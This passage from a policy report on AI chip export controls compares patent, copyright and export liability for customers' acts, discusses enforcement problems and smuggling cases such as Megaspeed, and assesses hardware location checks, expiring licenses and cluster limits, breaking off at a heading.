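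In practice, a company can therefore know a great deal about its customers' infringement and keep serving them. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* argues that the decision has made an older protection in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act almost pointless. The Act protects internet providers that take certain steps against infringers, such as disconnecting repeat offenders. The article says a provider with many lawful users can now avoid liability by doing nothing. This seems slightly overstated, since a provider could still lose if it advertised its service to pirates, but it describes Cox's position fairly well.

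*Cox* brings copyright law closer to patent law, where selling an ordinary product knowing that some buyers will infringe has never been enough for contributory infringement. As a copyright case, it does not change the wording of § 271.

### Five differences from export law

The table compares a seller's liability under patent, copyright and export control law for what its customers do. The export column also includes the seller's own duty to get a license, since BIS can often enforce that duty without proving that anyone else did anything wrong.

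| | Patent law | Copyright law | Export law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone else break the law? | Yes for inducement and contributory infringement in the US; § 271(f) has its own test | Yes | Yes for causing or aiding a violation; no for shipping without a required license or soliciting a violation |
| Mental state | Knowledge that the customer's acts infringe, or willful blindness | Intent, shown by inducement or a service tailored to infringement | Often none for controls on items; knowledge for most controls on use |
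| Substantial lawful uses | Protect a seller from contributory infringement but not from inducement | Protect a seller that doesn't promote infringement | No general defense, though BIS can consider them when it reviews a license |
| Acts abroad | Infringement must usually happen in the US; § 271(f) covers some exported parts | Copying must usually happen in the US | BIS can regulate reexports, transfers within a foreign country and some foreign-made goods |
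| Remedy | Damages, court orders and import bans | Damages and court orders | A license before shipment; fines, prison and loss of export rights after a violation |

The most important difference is probably the treatment of lawful uses. "Dual-use" goods have civilian uses by definition, so an exception for products with substantial lawful uses, like the one in *Sony*, would exempt nearly everything on BIS's control list. An exporter needs a license to send an H100 to China even if a hospital there will use it to read scans. Restricting a product with lawful uses is easier to justify for exports because BIS can approve the hospital's order and refuse another buyer's, whereas a court ban on the Betamax would have taken it away from everyone. The license requirement is less reasonable when BIS takes months to answer or refuses nearly every application, since lawful buyers then lose the product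 too.

The remedies also suit different kinds of harm. A patent owner often wants money, and a royalty can make up for most of its loss. Finjan could collect for locked modules years after the sale. If someone uses unlocked chips to train a model for weapons research, the model still exists after they are fined. This is a good reason for BIS to act before delivery, even though this burdens companies that would never have caused harm. An ITC import ban resembles a license requirement because it stops future shipments, but the ITC has to find a violation first.

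The scanner case reverses the locations in the Malaysian one. Suprema was in Korea, but US law applied to both its conduct and its customer's because the customer infringed in the United States. In the Malaysian case, the chip designer is in the United States and its customer does the unlocking in Malaysia. Ordinary patent inducement fits that case badly. So does copyright inducement, because a federal appeals court held in *Subafilms v. MGM-Pathé* (1994) that authorizing copying from within the United States is not infringement if all the copying happens abroad. Section 271(f)(1) is a better model because its test is whether the foreign act would have infringed if it had happened in the United States, so the customer doesn't have to break any US law.

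### An export rule based on inducement

BIS could write a similar rule for chips. The version here is hypothetical:

A company can violate the EAR by supplying a chip, software or technical help from the United States and actively encouraging a customer abroad to raise a chip above a 3A090 threshold. This is a violation if the company intends that result or is willfully blind to it, the customer then raises the chip above the threshold, and nobody has obtained the license the company would have needed to ship the chip in its final condition.

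The last condition, which comes from § 271(f)(1), covers cases where the operator breaks no law. Even if the Malaysian operator may lawfully unlock its own chips, the designer would be liable for encouraging it, because exporting the chips to Malaysia already unlocked would have required a license. BIS would probably want the rule to depend on something the company sends abroad, since the 2018 export control law deals mainly with exports, reexports and transfers. A rule that punished encouragement alone would be easier to challenge, including on free-speech grounds.

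BIS could also borrow the idea of a tailored service from *Cox*. Supplying a tool would count as encouragement if the tool had no substantial use except to raise chips past the threshold without a license. A key tied to the serial number of a chip in Malaysia would meet that test. A general key that also worked on chips in Texas might not, because it would have many lawful uses there. The company could argue that it had sold the key mainly to Americans.

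Suppose the designer sells its 20,000 locked chips and never mentions the disabled units. A year later, programmers in Berlin publish a way around the lock, and the Malaysian operator uses it. The designer is not liable under the rule, which seems fair if the lock was a good one. Western Digital was in a similar position when it sold drives containing circuits it never enabled. But the chips have gained 58 million TPP in total without BIS review.

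The silent designer would also escape liability if it had only been careless about the lock. If BIS followed *Grokster*, it could use a weak lock as evidence of intent only alongside other evidence. If the designer's emails showed that it had weakened the lock so that customers could break it, the design would be an active step and the designer could be liable. BIS's encryption policy is stricter about weak locks because it applies regardless of the manufacturer's intent.

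A designer that advertises the unlocking is the easiest case. If it publishes instructions and the operator follows them, it has encouraged the change and plainly intended it. But BIS hardly needs a new rule here, since a brochure giving the unlocked speed would already bring the chip under 3A090. The new rule would add more when the encouragement is private, such as when an engineer explains the method on a call or a sales manager teaches it to resellers. Suprema helped Mentalix privately. Without a brochure, private help would be harder for BIS to detect.

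The rule fails badly when customers misuse a designer's chips without encouragement. Suppose the designer's update service shows that 14,000 of the 20,000 chips are running unlocked. The designer says nothing, keeps sending everyone the same drivers, and sells another 5,000 of the same model to similar customers. At the same rate, those customers will unlock 3,500 of them. The designer knows this about as well as Cox knew that its subscribers were copying music, but under the logic of *Cox* it isn't liable. The EAR's ban on servicing might not apply either, because the unlocking may not be a violation.

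BIS could deal with this designer by adding a knowledge test for later sales. Once a company knew that a large share of a model's buyers were unlocking it, the company would need a license to ship more of that model. It wouldn't be liable for the chips it had sold before it found out. This test would be closer to BIS's usual approach than to *Cox*. BIS would have to decide what counts as a large share. A threshold of 50 percent would be easy to defend, but if it were 5 percent, a few hobbyists could cut off a product's sales to everyone else.

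### The case for and against an inducement rule

The best argument for the rule is that it would not affect ordinary trade. A shop that sells gaming cards would not have to investigate its customers, and a distributor would not have to find out how many disabled circuits each chip contains. A company could mostly comply by controlling what its own staff say and do, which would not be enough under a rule that reclassified a chip whenever an outsider found a way to make it faster.

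The approach also makes sense for software that improves many chips at once. A new compiler might double the speed of every accelerator a company sells, and nearly all of the compiler's users could be banks, universities and hospitals. A license requirement would burden all of them. If the rule covered use as well as TPP, BIS could leave the compiler uncontrolled and still act against a company that helped a particular customer use it on an unlawful supercomputer. BIS would not have to decide how much a compiler may speed up a chip. Copyright law treated the Betamax and Grokster in roughly the same way.

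The main argument against the rule is that it would apply too late. The designer would violate it only after the customer had unlocked the chips and gained the computing power. The legal process would take longer still. Cross Match complained to the ITC in May 2010, the ITC barred the scanners 17 months later, and the last appeal ended in September 2015. Many AI chips would do most of their valuable work in less time than that. BIS could shorten the delay by prohibiting attempts to induce an upgrade, but it would still have to learn about them.

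Intent is also hard to prove. The ITC had confidential records of how Suprema and Mentalix worked together, and both companies took part in the case. BIS could demand the California designer's emails, but it would have more trouble getting the Malaysian operator's and little chance of getting a Beijing tenant's. A careful designer would leave few emails, since it could train its engineers to refuse questions about unlocking and count on customers to work out the method themselves.

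The rule could even reward designers for not tracking their chips, because tracking could create evidence of intent. *Global-Tech* would help only if BIS could show that a designer had believed something was wrong and had deliberately avoided finding out. BIS could reduce this problem by requiring designers of locked chips to keep activation records, but that would impose some of the burden that the inducement rule was supposed to spare them.

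A license requirement is clearly better for a key that takes a chip over the threshold. The designer knows what the key does, and BIS can review it before the customer gets the extra computing power. An inducement rule is more useful for engineering help and general software, where a license requirement would cover far too many lawful customers.

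## Finding and proving violations after export

BIS can enforce these rules only if it finds out what happens to chips after they leave the seller. Suppose it hears in March 2027 that the Malaysian operator has sent 500 unlocked chips to Shenzhen and rented another 3,000 to a Beijing AI company, all without a license. The rental comes to 15.6 million TPP, which is over the limit in § 744.24. Investigators could prove the shipment mostly by showing where the 500 chips went, but for the rental they would have to show who was using part of a cluster, on which days, and what the operator knew about that customer.

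### Locating the chips

Accelerators have serial numbers, and each sale produces invoices, freight bills and customs declarations. Investigators can compare what the seller shipped with what the importer declared, and then with what is in the racks. A visit can sometimes show whether the goods and the customer are where the paperwork places them. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged two people over shipments by ALX Solutions, a small California company. According to the complaint, a US officer in Singapore could neither confirm that one large order had arrived nor find the customer at its listed address.

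Chips get harder to trace with each resale. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to distributors or data centers, so it may have to ask several companies to find out where a chip ended up. If investigators find that 500 chips are missing in Malaysia, they still need a shipping record, a witness, or a photograph of a serial number in Shenzhen to show that the chips went to China. Finding an H200 in China is weaker evidence of a violation than it used to be, because BIS has licensed some sales there since January 2026 and investigators now have to rule out a licensed shipment.

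Thorough inspections take a long time. The operator's other 19,500 chips would fill about 2,440 eight-chip servers, and at two minutes a server, one officer would need about 80 hours to read the serial numbers. Inspecting a small sample is faster but makes it easier to deceive the inspectors. In a March 2026 indictment, prosecutors alleged that people linked to the server maker Supermicro had used non-working replicas to do this. Location checks built into the chips could make visits less important, though few chips abroad have them today.

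### Identifying the real user

Even if all the chips are in the right building, investigators need to know who is renting them, and the operator's contract may name only a reseller in Singapore. They can look at company registries, login records and the people who negotiated the deal, but payments are often the best evidence because someone has to supply the money. In the ALX case, prosecutors said that companies in Hong Kong and China, rather than the supposed recipients, had paid for the goods.

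Ownership is easier to conceal than a delivery address. A registry may list a local director or a holding company without showing who controls the customer, and some countries do not publish owners' names at all. Investigators also have to establish who owned the customer when it used the chips. If a Chinese group bought the customer in April, the customer's rental in March may have been lawful.

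### What ran on the chips

A large cluster uses a program called a scheduler to assign chips to jobs. An investigator might find in the scheduler's logs that one account ran a single job on 3,000 chips for 40 days. That would be strong evidence that the customer was training a large model, but the investigator could not tell from the logs what the model was for. Proving military use would require the customer's data, its messages or the model itself, all of which the customer probably keeps in Beijing.

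The operator owns the logs and keeps them mainly for billing and repairs. The EAR require companies to keep records of export transactions for five years, but that rule was written for invoices and shipping papers, and it is unclear whether it covers a data center's job logs. The operator may delete the logs after 30 days for ordinary reasons, and may have promised its customers not to look at their data.

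Use can also change quickly. The Beijing company might rent 2,000 chips on Monday and 3,000 on Thursday, and a local bank might be using the same chips a week later. An inspector who came on Monday would correctly report that the operator was under the limit. By contrast, a chip in Shenzhen is evidence of an unlicensed shipment for as long as it stays there.

Chinese developers sometimes name their hardware in technical papers and software instructions, as Tencent did with the H20. This helps investigators choose whom to look at. But a paper that mentions 2,000 H100s doesn't normally identify their owner or the country they were in.

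### What the seller knew

Investigators have to reconstruct what the seller's staff had been told before each shipment. A US company will normally have to produce emails, customer-screening files and notes of site visits if investigators ask for them. Phone calls and messaging apps that delete old messages leave less evidence. Lawyers often run a company's inquiry into a suspicious customer, and the company can then claim attorney-client privilege and refuse to disclose some of what it learned.

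When chips are sold through a long chain of companies, different companies know different facts about the sale. A distributor's salesman may know that the tenant is Chinese, while the chip designer knows only who the distributor is. Investigators would have to show that the salesman told someone at the designer, or that the designer ignored facts it already had.

### Evidence and suspects abroad

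US agents cannot search a data center in Johor on their own authority. BIS needs the host government's cooperation for an inspection, and prosecutors who want foreign bank records or testimony usually have to make a formal request that can take months. Extradition generally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, which can be a problem when the rule exists only in US law. China has no extradition treaty with the United States.

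Singapore avoided part of this problem in February 2025 by charging three men with fraud. Prosecutors alleged that the men had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that probably contained Nvidia chips. The prosecutors did not have to enforce a US export rule, because lying to a supplier was already an offense in Singapore.

BIS can also act without proving a violation. It can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, so BIS could cut the Malaysian operator off from new chips on evidence too weak to convict its managers.

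### Smuggling cases in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on November 16 that the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The table lists four of the main US cases and the Singapore case. Everything in it except the guilty pleas is an allegation.

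| Case | Conduct | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, February 2025 | Three men allegedly lied about the end users of servers worth about $390 million | Fraud charges |
| ALX Solutions, August 2025 | Two people allegedly shipped chips worth tens of millions of dollars without licenses | Criminal complaint |
| Florida, November 2025 | Four people allegedly sent about 400 A100s to China and tried to send newer chips | Indictment |
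| Hao Global, December 2025 | A Texas company and its owner exported, or tried to export, H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million | Guilty pleas, and charges against two other people |
| Supermicro, March 2026 | Three people linked to the company allegedly helped divert servers to China, out of about $2.5 billion sold to one Southeast Asian buyer | Indictment |

The US cases in the table all concern hardware that allegedly went to China. None requires prosecutors to prove that a customer unlocked a chip, joined chips into an unlawful cluster or rented them to the wrong company. This is partly because the control on rentals is new, but it also suggests that prosecutors prefer cases they can prove with shipping papers, payments and messages.

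### The Megaspeed case

The largest known dispute over diverted chips concerns Megaspeed, a data center company based in Singapore. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 GPUs. Much of that hardware went to data centers in Malaysia.

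Megaspeed is suspected of two main activities, which have different legal consequences. One is helping to move chips to China, which would have required a license. The other, which McQue reports, is selling Chinese companies remote access to chips elsewhere, which was probably lawful in many cases before November 19, 2026. Its ownership also matters. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had been part of a Chinese gaming company until 2023. If it still had a Chinese parent when it bought the chips, its suppliers would have needed licenses wherever they delivered the chips.

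The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, and BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation. This account comes from the departments' joint statement, in which they did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that US authorities first asked for records connected to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

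Commerce's handling of the case is disputed. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects the press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials. According to these reports, Teter emailed BIS staff in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had allowed Nvidia to contact them. The staff declined to meet him, and Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly by the book". Commerce later paused its work at the Justice Department's request. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

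Cooperation with Singapore was also poor. Singapore detained Alice Huang in 2025 and asked the United States for help that September, but says it received "limited information or assistance". Singapore's own investigation concerns corporate fraud and false statements to suppliers, and its home affairs ministry says it did not investigate her over alleged ties to China.

*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's comparison of Nvidia's statements with other records. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had told US officials its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did. That shortfall is more than a third of all the GPUs Megaspeed reportedly acquired. Nvidia also told officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

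According to trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, into Malaysia in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. The records do not establish who sold the chips or whether Nvidia knew about the delivery. But Nvidia told Bloomberg that same month that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off, and that the government had said no. This is hard to reconcile with a ban that began in June, unless Nvidia was asking whether the law required a ban it had already adopted voluntarily.

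A count can be incomplete for innocent reasons. For example, hardware can sit in a warehouse for months while a data center waits for power. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked more warehouses holding the missing equipment, but it did not say how many chips it found there.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who is not related to Alice Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026 that Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's Malaysian sites and found no evidence of diversion. Some of the equipment was still in boxes. *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (IANS, 2026) reports that Huang said Teter stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips. He also said he did not think the company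 had ever supplied controlled chips to any buyer that it believed to be involved in diversion.

Nvidia stopped sales over unopened boxes, as a careful seller should, and this is some evidence in its favor. It is harder to explain why Nvidia accepted this customer at all. Teter said that Megaspeed had raised no "red flags" in Nvidia's review, even though it had no revenue and its ownership was unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no ‘red flags’ during customer review* (2026). A new company can have no revenue for innocent reasons, but one that also had unclear owners and billions of dollars to spend on controlled chips should have prompted a lot of questions, even before BIS listed buyers with no history before October 2022 as a warning sign in May 2025.

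On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy called the allegations groundless smears. Jensen Huang acknowledged having an affair with her, and Nvidia's board opened an investigation. He says he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. Megaspeed says she left Megaspeed in August 2025.

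NVIDIA announced on November 12 that its chief executive had resigned, and named its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as his interim replacement. Eleven days later the board voted unanimously to reinstate him. NVIDIA said the board had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. The independent directors' investigation continues. The board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company has created the post of chief compliance officer.

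Three House committee chairmen asked Jensen Huang for a closed briefing in early November (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang*, 2026). House lawmakers questioned him for more than 11 hours on December 1 (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee said afterwards that Huang's testimony had shown "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026). The chairman's remark is not a legal finding, although the phrase has a legal meaning.

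The Senate Banking Committee held its hearing two days later. Its chairman, Tim Scott, promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that chips supplied to Megaspeed had turned up in Shanghai. Serial numbers confirming those reports would be much stronger evidence of diversion than a gap in an inventory. House Democrats have also asked Commerce for records on whether the inquiry was halted (EconoTimes, *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case*, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify on December 17, and the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

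Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". It has since hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count, with every serial number matched to sales records from Nvidia and its partners, would be good evidence against large-scale smuggling, but it would not show who had been using the chips.

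US prosecutors allege that Megaspeed and its Chinese customers used an elaborate evasion scheme to obtain restricted Nvidia technology, Chastain (2026) reported on December 8 in *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed*. No court has ruled on the allegation.

### Estimates of smuggling and remote use

The best-known estimate of smuggling comes from a 2025 report by Grunewald and Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They used public evidence, such as press reports of particular deals. Because they had to guess how much smuggling went unreported, the range is more informative than the median.

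In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US government stopped H20 sales. At an assumed $50,000 for each chip and its share of a server, that is about 20,000 chips. This is a minimum because it includes only sales that the newspaper could trace.

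Prosecutors have probably charged people over only a small part of the trade. The median estimate for a single year is 140,000 chips, which would cost $4.2 billion at $30,000 each. The $160 million in the Hao Global case would be about 4 percent of that. The sales in the Supermicro case are much larger, but prosecutors do not claim that all of those servers went to China.

Public figures for remote use mostly describe single deals, and adding them up would give a misleading total. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia. In March 2026 the paper reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. At 40,000 TPP a chip, the Indonesian deal would total nearly eight times the current limit in § 744.24, and the Malaysian deal would total 120 times the limit. Both reports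 came before the limit existed, so neither shows a violation.

If Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs were each only as fast as an H100, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion, roughly 180 times the limit. That total is a rough ceiling on the computing power Chinese companies could have used. Their share could be anywhere from none to nearly all, since Megaspeed's customer records are not public.

### BIS's staff and budget

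BIS has a small budget for this work. Congress gave it $235 million for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, up from $191 million the year before. The $235 million covers licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for every kind of dual-use product, and is about 5 percent of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia hardware. BIS has had 500 to 600 employees in recent years.

BIS has about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. In 2025 one officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region where much of the suspected diversion takes place. BIS can also send agents from the United States and ask embassy staff for help, and in a typical recent year it has completed more than a thousand end-use checks worldwide. But most of these checks don't involve AI chips, and checking a machine tool, which stays in one place and does one job, is much simpler than checking a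 rented cluster.

The Commerce and Justice departments say in their joint statement that export penalties have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. A few settlements can account for much of such an increase. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million in February 2026 over shipments to a Chinese chipmaker. Large penalties probably make big US companies more careful, but they are weak evidence of how often BIS detects violations by small distributors abroad.

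The November 2026 rule will add to BIS's workload because the agency must now process license applications for five more countries, review data centers' customers, and check compliance with any license conditions. More officers in Southeast Asia would help, but requiring data centers to keep usage records and show them to BIS would probably help more.

### Records that large data centers leave

A smuggler can hide a box of chips fairly easily, but a big data center is much harder to hide because it needs land, cooling equipment and a contract for several megawatts of electricity. Its builders, landlord and power company all have records. In the Megaspeed case, two data center operators made statements that cast doubt on what Nvidia had told the government about its visits.

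Large rentals leave a financial trail too. At $1 per chip-hour, 3,000 chips cost about $26 million a year. The parties will normally want a written contract specifying how many chips the customer gets and what happens when chips fail. The operator has to bill the customer, and the customer has to pay through a bank. Dollar payments usually pass through a bank in the United States, where prosecutors can subpoena the records without asking another government.

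Support from the chipmaker may be the most useful source of evidence. Accelerators fail often enough that a large cluster regularly needs replacements, and a request for one normally includes a serial number and a delivery address. According to Stanciuc, Commerce has let Nvidia keep sending parts to Megaspeed since the 2025 ban. Those shipments could help investigators locate some of the chips. Engineers who help a customer tune a large job may also learn how many chips it is using and, sometimes, who the customer is.

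These records are most useful against large, long-running violations. A customer that rents 3,000 chips for a year will leave plenty of evidence, while one that goes slightly over the limit for a weekend may leave only a billing entry and some logs that the operator soon deletes. BIS can make violations easier to find and prove by requiring operators, as a license condition, to keep their scheduler logs and customer ownership records for several years. It has much less leverage over an operator that never applied for a license.

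In the Malaysian case, investigators could start with the designer in California. Its activation records would identify the unlocked chips, and its support staff might have dealt with engineers from the Beijing company. Bank records could connect the reseller's payments to Beijing. If the Malaysian government then helped investigators get the operator's contracts and logs, they would have a good chance of proving that the operator rented out 3,000 chips without a license. They would probably still not know what the Beijing company had trained on the chips.

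## Limits and checks built into the chips

In the Malaysian case, investigators might learn about the 500 smuggled chips only months after they left, from bank records or a stray serial number. If the chips had to pass a location check every day, BIS could know within a day or two that 500 of them had stopped passing it. Engineers have proposed building this check into accelerators, along with several stricter ones. The location check is cheap and can run on some existing chips. The checks aimed at unlocking, clustering and rentals are harder to build, and most need new hardware.

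### Measuring distance by delay

The location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the signature against a public key the manufacturer has on file for that chip, and measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance because the number is new each time, and no other machine can give it unless someone has extracted the private key.

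Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If the landmark server is in Singapore and the data center is 30 kilometers away in Johor, the signal spends 0.3 milliseconds traveling. The chip and the network equipment might add 0.9, for a total of 1.2 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 120 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer over fiber, and about 17 even over a straight radio link, so the 1.2-millisecond answer rules out Shenzhen. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds proves very little, because the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometers away or nearby on a slow network.

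*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that measurements from several servers can narrow down the area where a chip could be. It is still hard to tell which country a chip is in near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometers from China, so a chip that answers a server there in two milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China.

A chip's owner can easily make the chip look farther away by adding delay, but making it look nearer is harder. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that private fiber and fast links can mislead a system that estimates location from delay. These connections work best against a system that assumes ordinary internet speeds, since they can be much faster than the usual route. They can't defeat a maximum distance calculated from the speed of light, but that limit is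 only useful if a landmark server is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, with the higher annual figure equal to the price of about 400 H100s.

A failed check doesn't affect how the chip runs and only gives someone a reason to investigate. Chips can't respond while they are in transit or in a warehouse, so the check could not have shown what was in Megaspeed's unopened boxes. For chips that don't respond, Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests, which give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If 500 of the operator's 20,000 chips were in China, a random request for 100 chips would have about a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the 500.

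The location check is designed to detect only whether a chip has moved since it was sold. A chip still passes if someone unlocks it, adds it to a cluster or rents it out without moving it.

### Prototypes and Nvidia's own software

Avellar and Grunewald report that a "rudimentary" version of the delay check has already worked on Nvidia's H100. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites the H100 demonstrations as a reason to require the technology. The demonstrations show that an existing chip can do the signing and answering, but they are weak evidence of how well the system would work on thousands of chips whose owners wanted to deceive it.

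In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which was optional for customers at first. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Nvidia said on November 30, 2026, that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" outside the United States. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes monitoring as a condition of official partner status.

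Nvidia's location-tracking tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs and combines communication delays with operating data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia does not appear to have published how often the tool gets a chip's location wrong, or whether it has found a smuggled one. Nvidia sold the chips and also runs the servers that measure the delays, so it would be the first to see evidence that the chips had moved.

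The industry has expressed more doubt about tracking chips in public than Nvidia reportedly did in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed and which rests on conversations with no written record. Still, Nvidia now requires its customers to use a location tool, which makes it hard to argue that basic tracking is infeasible.

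### Signed firmware

Modern accelerators generally check a digital signature before they load firmware. The designer signs each release with a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key. If someone has altered the firmware, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't load it. This would stop the Malaysian operator's engineers from rewriting the firmware to switch on the locked arithmetic units, but the designer could still sign firmware that does so. Signing also doesn't prevent mistakes, such as Nvidia's accidental release in 2021 of a developer driver that lifted the company's own limit on cryptocurrency mining.

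An old release with a genuine signature can still be dangerous. If version 3 has a flaw that version 4 fixes, an attacker can try to reinstall version 3. Some chips prevent this by permanently recording the oldest version they will accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100 appears to have this protection, but that the protection is probably not secure enough for verification and that new chips could be needed.

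A chip can also sign a report of the firmware it is running. These reports would show the designer how many of its chips customers had unlocked.

### Licenses that run out

Under an expiring license, a chip would work only for a fixed time or a fixed amount of computing. Before the license ran out, the manufacturer, BIS or both would sign a new one for that chip's serial number. Without a new license, the chip would slow down or stop. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* calls this offline licensing. The operator could load each license as a file, so the chip would not need a constant network connection.

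A license that limits the number of operations does not require a secure clock inside the chip. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, a license for 3 × 10²¹ operations would last about 88 days. An owner who left the chip idle would keep the unused operations.

The license can't detect misuse by itself, since a chip works the same for a Malaysian bank as for a Beijing AI company, but it would let BIS act on evidence from elsewhere. If the chips had 90-day licenses and BIS learned of the unlawful rental in March 2027 and stopped renewing them, all the chips would stop working by June, including the 500 in Shenzhen that no court order could recover. BIS's rule on software keys already covers keys that renew a right to use hardware, so its authority over renewals would be fairly clear for chips that need an export license.

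Honest customers would bear much of the burden. The operator would need about 81,000 renewals a year for its 20,000 chips, and a fault at the manufacturer could shut down a hospital's computers as well as a smuggler's. A grace period would help, but smugglers would get it too. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in May 2025 that Foster wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Congress has mostly pursued tracking.

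### Limits on cluster size

Burga also suggests selling chips in fixed sets. Each chip in a set of 64 would check the identities of its neighbors and open its fast links only to the other 63. All other traffic would go through a slow connection. The manufacturer would hold the key that signs the list of members, and would have to sign a new list each time a failed chip was replaced.

The slow connection is meant to make it impractical to train a large model across many sets of chips. In the simplest method, each set training a model with 70 billion weights would send about 140 gigabytes of changes after every step, at two bytes per weight. A set of 64 chips could send this in less than a twentieth of a second if each chip sent 50 gigabytes a second, but it would need 140 seconds through a shared connection of one gigabyte a second. If the arithmetic for a step took 10 seconds, the slow connection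 would leave the chips idle more than 90 percent of the time.

Developers can get around much of this by exchanging changes less often. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method that trained small language models about as well with groups of chips communicating 500 times less often. With one exchange every 500 steps, the sets in this example would spend 140 seconds sending data for every 5,000 seconds of arithmetic. Larger models may lose more quality, but a few years of software improvements could weaken a limit that looks strict today.

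Fixed sets would directly limit clustering, which the thresholds in 3A090 do not address. Buyers would still have useful chips, because 64 accelerators can run most trained models without connecting to others. Fixed sets would not restrict rentals, since an operator could rent 50 sets to a Beijing company as easily as one.

### Reports of how a chip is used

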